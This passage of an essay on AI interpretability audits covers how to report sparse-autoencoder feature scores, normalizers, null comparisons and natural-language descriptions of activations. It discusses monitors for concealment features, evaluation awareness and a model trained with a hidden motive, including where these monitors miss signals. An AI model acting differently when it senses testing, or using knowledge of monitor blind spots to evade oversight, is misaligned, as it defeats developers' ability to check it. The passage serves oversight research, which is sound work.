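Readers can catch that mistake if the auditor publishes five things about each reported feature.

| Field | What to give | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | The mean in each checkpoint, with its standard error | Whether the change is larger than the noise |
| Normalizer | The divisor's value and the corpus it came from | What the score was before division |
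| Features searched | How many features competed for a place on the list | How high a score chance alone would produce |
| Null comparison | The same score where the change is known to be absent | What the method reports anyway |
| Output effect | The output, the dose and the result, or "not measured" | Whether the feature affects behaviour |

The SAE, the layer, the decoder lengths, the checkpoints and the prompts are usually the same for every feature, so the auditor can describe them once. The auditor should also state whether each feature was scored on the same prompts used to select it for the list, because those scores tend to be too high.

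The normalizer is easy to leave out because a percentage looks complete without it. Researchers often report how much of a model's prediction loss an SAE recovers:

share recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place, and L₀ is the loss after replacing the activations with a baseline, often zeros. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. With a milder baseline that gives a loss of 4.0, the same SAE recovers 75%. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) complained that papers report such losses on a linear scale, although a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. The commenter leogao replied that the zero baseline also gives misleadingly big numbers. Bushnaq's point is a reason to publish the mean loss with and without the SAE, not only the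 difference.

### The record for feature C

Every value in this record is invented, and ± gives one standard error.

| Field | Feature C (invented values) |
|---|---|
| Mean activation, early | 0.010 ± 0.007 |
| Mean activation, late | 0.050 ± 0.007 |
| Raw change | +0.040 ± 0.010, or 4.0 standard errors |
| Normalizer | 0.25, C's maximum on 10 million tokens of general web text at the early checkpoint |
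| Normalized change | +0.16 |
| Features searched | 65,536 |
| Null comparison | Between two random halves of the prompts, 3 features rose by at least 4.0 standard errors; between checkpoints, 40 did |
| Output effect | Adding 0.04 raises the log-probability of beginning a refusal by 0.08; effect on concealment not measured |

If none of the 65,536 features had changed, about two would still reach 4.0 standard errors by chance, so finding three in the null comparison is unsurprising. Between the checkpoints, 40 features reached that level, which suggests about 3 of the 40 (8%) are false positives. Feature C is more likely than the average feature in that group to be a false positive because it only just reached the cut-off.

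| Headline | Does the record support it? |
|---|---|
| "The concealment feature probably rose" | Yes, though other prompts might show a smaller rise |
| "Of the four features, concealment moved furthest within its own range" | Yes, for this corpus |
| "The concealment feature grew fivefold" | No, the factor is too uncertain |
| "The concealment feature grew more than any other" | No, A rose by 0.80 |
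| "Training made the model more deceptive" | No, the auditor didn't measure deception |

The fivefold figure is unreliable because the early mean is only 1.4 standard errors above zero. If the errors in the two means are independent, a 95% interval for the growth factor starts at about 2 and has no upper limit. The only measured effect on behaviour is an increase of about 8% in the probability of a refusal, so a headline about deception would depend entirely on C's label.

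### Keeping scores comparable over time

A developer that audits every checkpoint needs scores that can be compared across checkpoints. The auditor can measure each feature's maximum once, at a reference checkpoint, and divide by that value from then on. Alternatively, the auditor can divide every score by the typical growth of anchor features, which represent things that training shouldn't affect, such as days of the week or chemical elements.

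In the next table, C's activations grow fivefold and then by another 20%, and its maximum grows with them. All the values are invented.

| Checkpoint | C's mean | Mean ÷ current maximum | Mean ÷ frozen maximum | Growth of anchors since early | Frozen score ÷ anchor growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| Final | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.32 | 0.18 |

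Dividing by the current maximum hides all of C's growth. Dividing by the frozen maximum shows it, but makes C appear to have kept growing after the late checkpoint. The anchors also grew by 20% over that period, so in the last column the final rise counts as general growth in the model's activations.

Frozen denominators assume that the reference value was a sensible unit and that the feature still represents the same concept. If one garbled token had pushed C's reference maximum to 1.25, every later score for C would be five times too small, which is another reason to prefer a high percentile to the maximum. A feature that was inactive at the reference checkpoint has a denominator of zero, so this method can't score the new features that an auditor may care about most. The denominators also become useless if the developer retrains the SAE, because the new features have different vectors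 and numbering.

An auditor who rescales by anchor features assumes that whatever changed the anchors changed every other feature by the same factor. Auditors have no equivalent of the known quantity of foreign bacteria that microbiome researchers can add to a sample, so they have to trust that nothing changed the anchors alone. Punctuation features would be a poor choice, since formatting features changed a lot on ordinary chat between the Sonnet 4.5 snapshots. Suppose an auditor used formatting features that had grown by 30% because training changed the model's layout habits. Dividing by that growth would lower Feature D's late mean from 4.40 to 3.38, and refusal would seem to have weakened by 15%.

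The auditor should therefore name the anchors before seeing the results and publish how much their growth varies. A shared factor is plausible if nearly all of them grew by 8–12%, but no single factor describes anchors that range from a 30% fall to a 60% rise. Anchors shouldn't be chosen because their scores stayed constant, since their growth factor will then be 1.00 whatever happened to the model. Anchors correct only for shared growth, so they can't be used to detect that C's own direction has turned away from its SAE feature.

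### What published audits disclose

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 contains four measurements of the model's internals, which supply different parts of the record.

| Measurement | Score | What the score is relative to | Control | Output effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features monitored during training | Whether a transcript reaches the 99th percentile | A calibration set, with no description of its contents | None reported | Not measured |
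| Probes for evaluation awareness | About 30% of the most realistic test transcripts score no higher than the median real session | Real coding sessions | The real sessions | Measured by steering |
| Steering against evaluation awareness | Behaviour scores with 95% intervals | Average activation length in the middle layer | Vectors from unrelated sentences | Measured |
| Grader awareness in text descriptions | About 5% of training episodes | All sampled episodes | Early experiments, without figures | Not measured |

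The steering experiment has the most complete record. A reader can work out the dose, a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer, and compare the effects with those of the control vectors. Besides the degraded answers, the card reports that one control vector reduced mentions of testing about as much as the awareness vectors did, which weakens the result. Anthropic drew the 200 scenarios from its standard audit pool, but they produced moderately more mentions of testing than the pool as a whole, so the rates don't describe ordinary audits.

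The probe result is clear without a unit. If the probes couldn't tell the test transcripts from real sessions, about 50% of the test transcripts would score at or below the real median, but only 30% did. Anthropic also warns that its exact figures aren't comparable with those for Opus 4.7 because the auditing procedure had changed slightly. Without that warning, readers might infer a trend.

The feature monitoring leaves out most of the record, but it was meant to find transcripts for people to review, and a percentile is enough for that. The missing details would matter to anyone comparing how often Opus 4.8 and another model were flagged. Anthropic chose the concepts in advance, which limits the search, although its automated procedure still had to select features for each concept. For Sonnet 4.5, the top-ten lists came with control datasets and steering tests, but without the size of each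 increase.

Research papers are similarly uneven. *Case Study*, a web page that assesses SAE features against standards from several sciences, finds none of its six measurement criteria fully met. For example, researchers usually decide what activation counts as "on" after seeing the data, and they don't systematically report how effect sizes vary across a dictionary. These verdicts are about typical features, and the page acknowledges that the strongest ones do better. Some of the verdicts are too sweeping. The page lists comparisons across architectures and side effects on other behaviour as untested, but Jiralerspong and Bricken have studied differences across architectures, and Naihin and Stambler measured how removing features for one concept affected others. Vetter and colleagues also reported a comparison that few papers include, steering with random features from the same top 200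 as their chosen ones.

### Objections to fuller reporting

One objection to reporting all of this is the compute it requires. Standard errors and a comparison between two halves of the prompts need only the activations the auditor has already collected. Measuring output effects takes far more compute. Steering with each of 65,536 features on 100 prompts would take about 6.6 million responses. Steering with ten listed features and ten random ones would take 2,000, so it is reasonable to measure output effects only for the features in the report. A null comparison that involves training another model could take much more compute, and a small developer might have to do without one.

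Developers may also want to keep activation sizes confidential. They can divide all the scores by one secret constant, which preserves the order of the features, the ratios between their scores and how many standard errors each change is from zero. The constant has to stay the same in later reports, and developers could share it privately with outside auditors. They can do all of this without publishing the features' vectors.

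Fuller reporting could also give a false impression of precision. Anthropic's estimate that 5% of training episodes showed unprompted, unstated grader awareness came from tens of thousands of episodes. With 20,000 episodes, the usual 95% interval would run from 4.7% to 5.3%, but it would cover only sampling error. The larger doubts are about the text descriptions and the classifier that read them. Anthropic writes that it doesn't trust the method to give precise estimates and that 5% could be too low, which is more useful than the narrow interval would have been. An auditor who publishes a standard error should state which sources of error it excludes.

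A more fundamental objection is that rankings only suggest hypotheses, and later tests settle them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) fits this view, describing how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress empirically. A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also supports the objection. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Text descriptions of the activations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and, without relying on the size of any score, found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

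This objection is convincing when a decisive test exists and someone runs it. A poor ranking then mostly wastes time on the features at the top. But it can leave an important feature so far down the list that nobody tests it, and tests of the features above it won't reveal the omission. If the report gives the number of features searched and the position of the cut-off, readers at least know how much went untested. The objection doesn't apply when a developer publishes a score as a finding in itself, such as a trend over training.

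### Text descriptions have no stated unit

Auditors increasingly read descriptions of activations instead of ranked lists. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to nearer-term safety work. Translating activations into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this in monitoring, though not as a primary line of defence. One reason for this work is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

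The natural language autoencoders behind much of this work scale every activation list to length 1 before describing it (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues), so two lists that point the same way get the same range of descriptions even if one is ten times as long. Scaling preserves the relative strength of concepts within a list, but the descriptions may omit weak concepts. Even at its peak, C accounts for only about 0.0015% of a typical list's squared length. The published autoencoders leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained, so training would barely reward them for mentioning C. A description might call a suspicion "slight" or "strong", but without calibration a reader can't convert those words into amounts or compare them between models.

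Researchers can turn descriptions back into numbers by counting. To measure evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as aware if at least one of 50 sampled descriptions referred to an evaluation. They call this rule arbitrary, and the choice of rule affects comparisons between models. The table compares their rule with a stricter one, supposing that awareness shows at 2% of tokens in one model's transcripts and 5% in another's.

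| Rule | 2% of tokens | 5% of tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 50 descriptions | 64% | 92% | 1.4 |
| At least two of 50 descriptions | 26% | 72% | 2.7 |

Both rules put the models in the same order but give different sizes for the gap between them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend treating the rate as a relative measure for comparing conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

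They have good evidence that the order is informative. Steering Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one, although some differences were within the noise.

Small rates are harder to interpret. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took roughly 4% as the noise floor and reported that ten of 16 evaluations exceeded 5%. But with only 50 transcripts, a 95% interval for the floor runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 6% or 7% isn't clearly above it. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On a blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model expressed it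 in writing, apparently because 50 tokens rarely included the short passage where the model mentioned being tested.

The descriptions can change even when the model doesn't. In another experiment, the researchers trained an autoencoder on a model with a known hidden motive and counted the descriptions that mentioned it. The count jumped about halfway through the autoencoder's training and then dropped, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. When they trained an autoencoder on a later layer of the same model, none of its descriptions mentioned the central motive, although they often covered specific habits that came from it. An auditor who wants to follow a trend therefore has to freeze the autoencoder, the layer and the grading prompt. As with a frozen denominator, this assumes that the old setup still works on the new checkpoint.

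A record for text descriptions would need those three details, the number of tokens sampled, the counting rule, and the rate on transcripts where the concept should be absent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report nearly all of this for evaluation awareness. They also checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 97% of them, which shows that the grader reads the descriptions correctly but doesn't show that the descriptions are true.

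The second half of the autoencoder, which rebuilds the activation list from the text, gives auditors one way to measure the claims in a description in a defined unit. An auditor can delete a claim, rebuild the list, and measure how much the error grows as a share of the variance. When the researchers tried this, deleting true claims about the input text increased the error more than deleting false ones. The results were too noisy to verify individual claims, and a repeated claim could seem unimportant because deleting one copy leaves the other. With many descriptions, though, auditors could average the increases to compare how much different themes contribute to the reconstruction, and then test the leading themes for an effect on the model's output.
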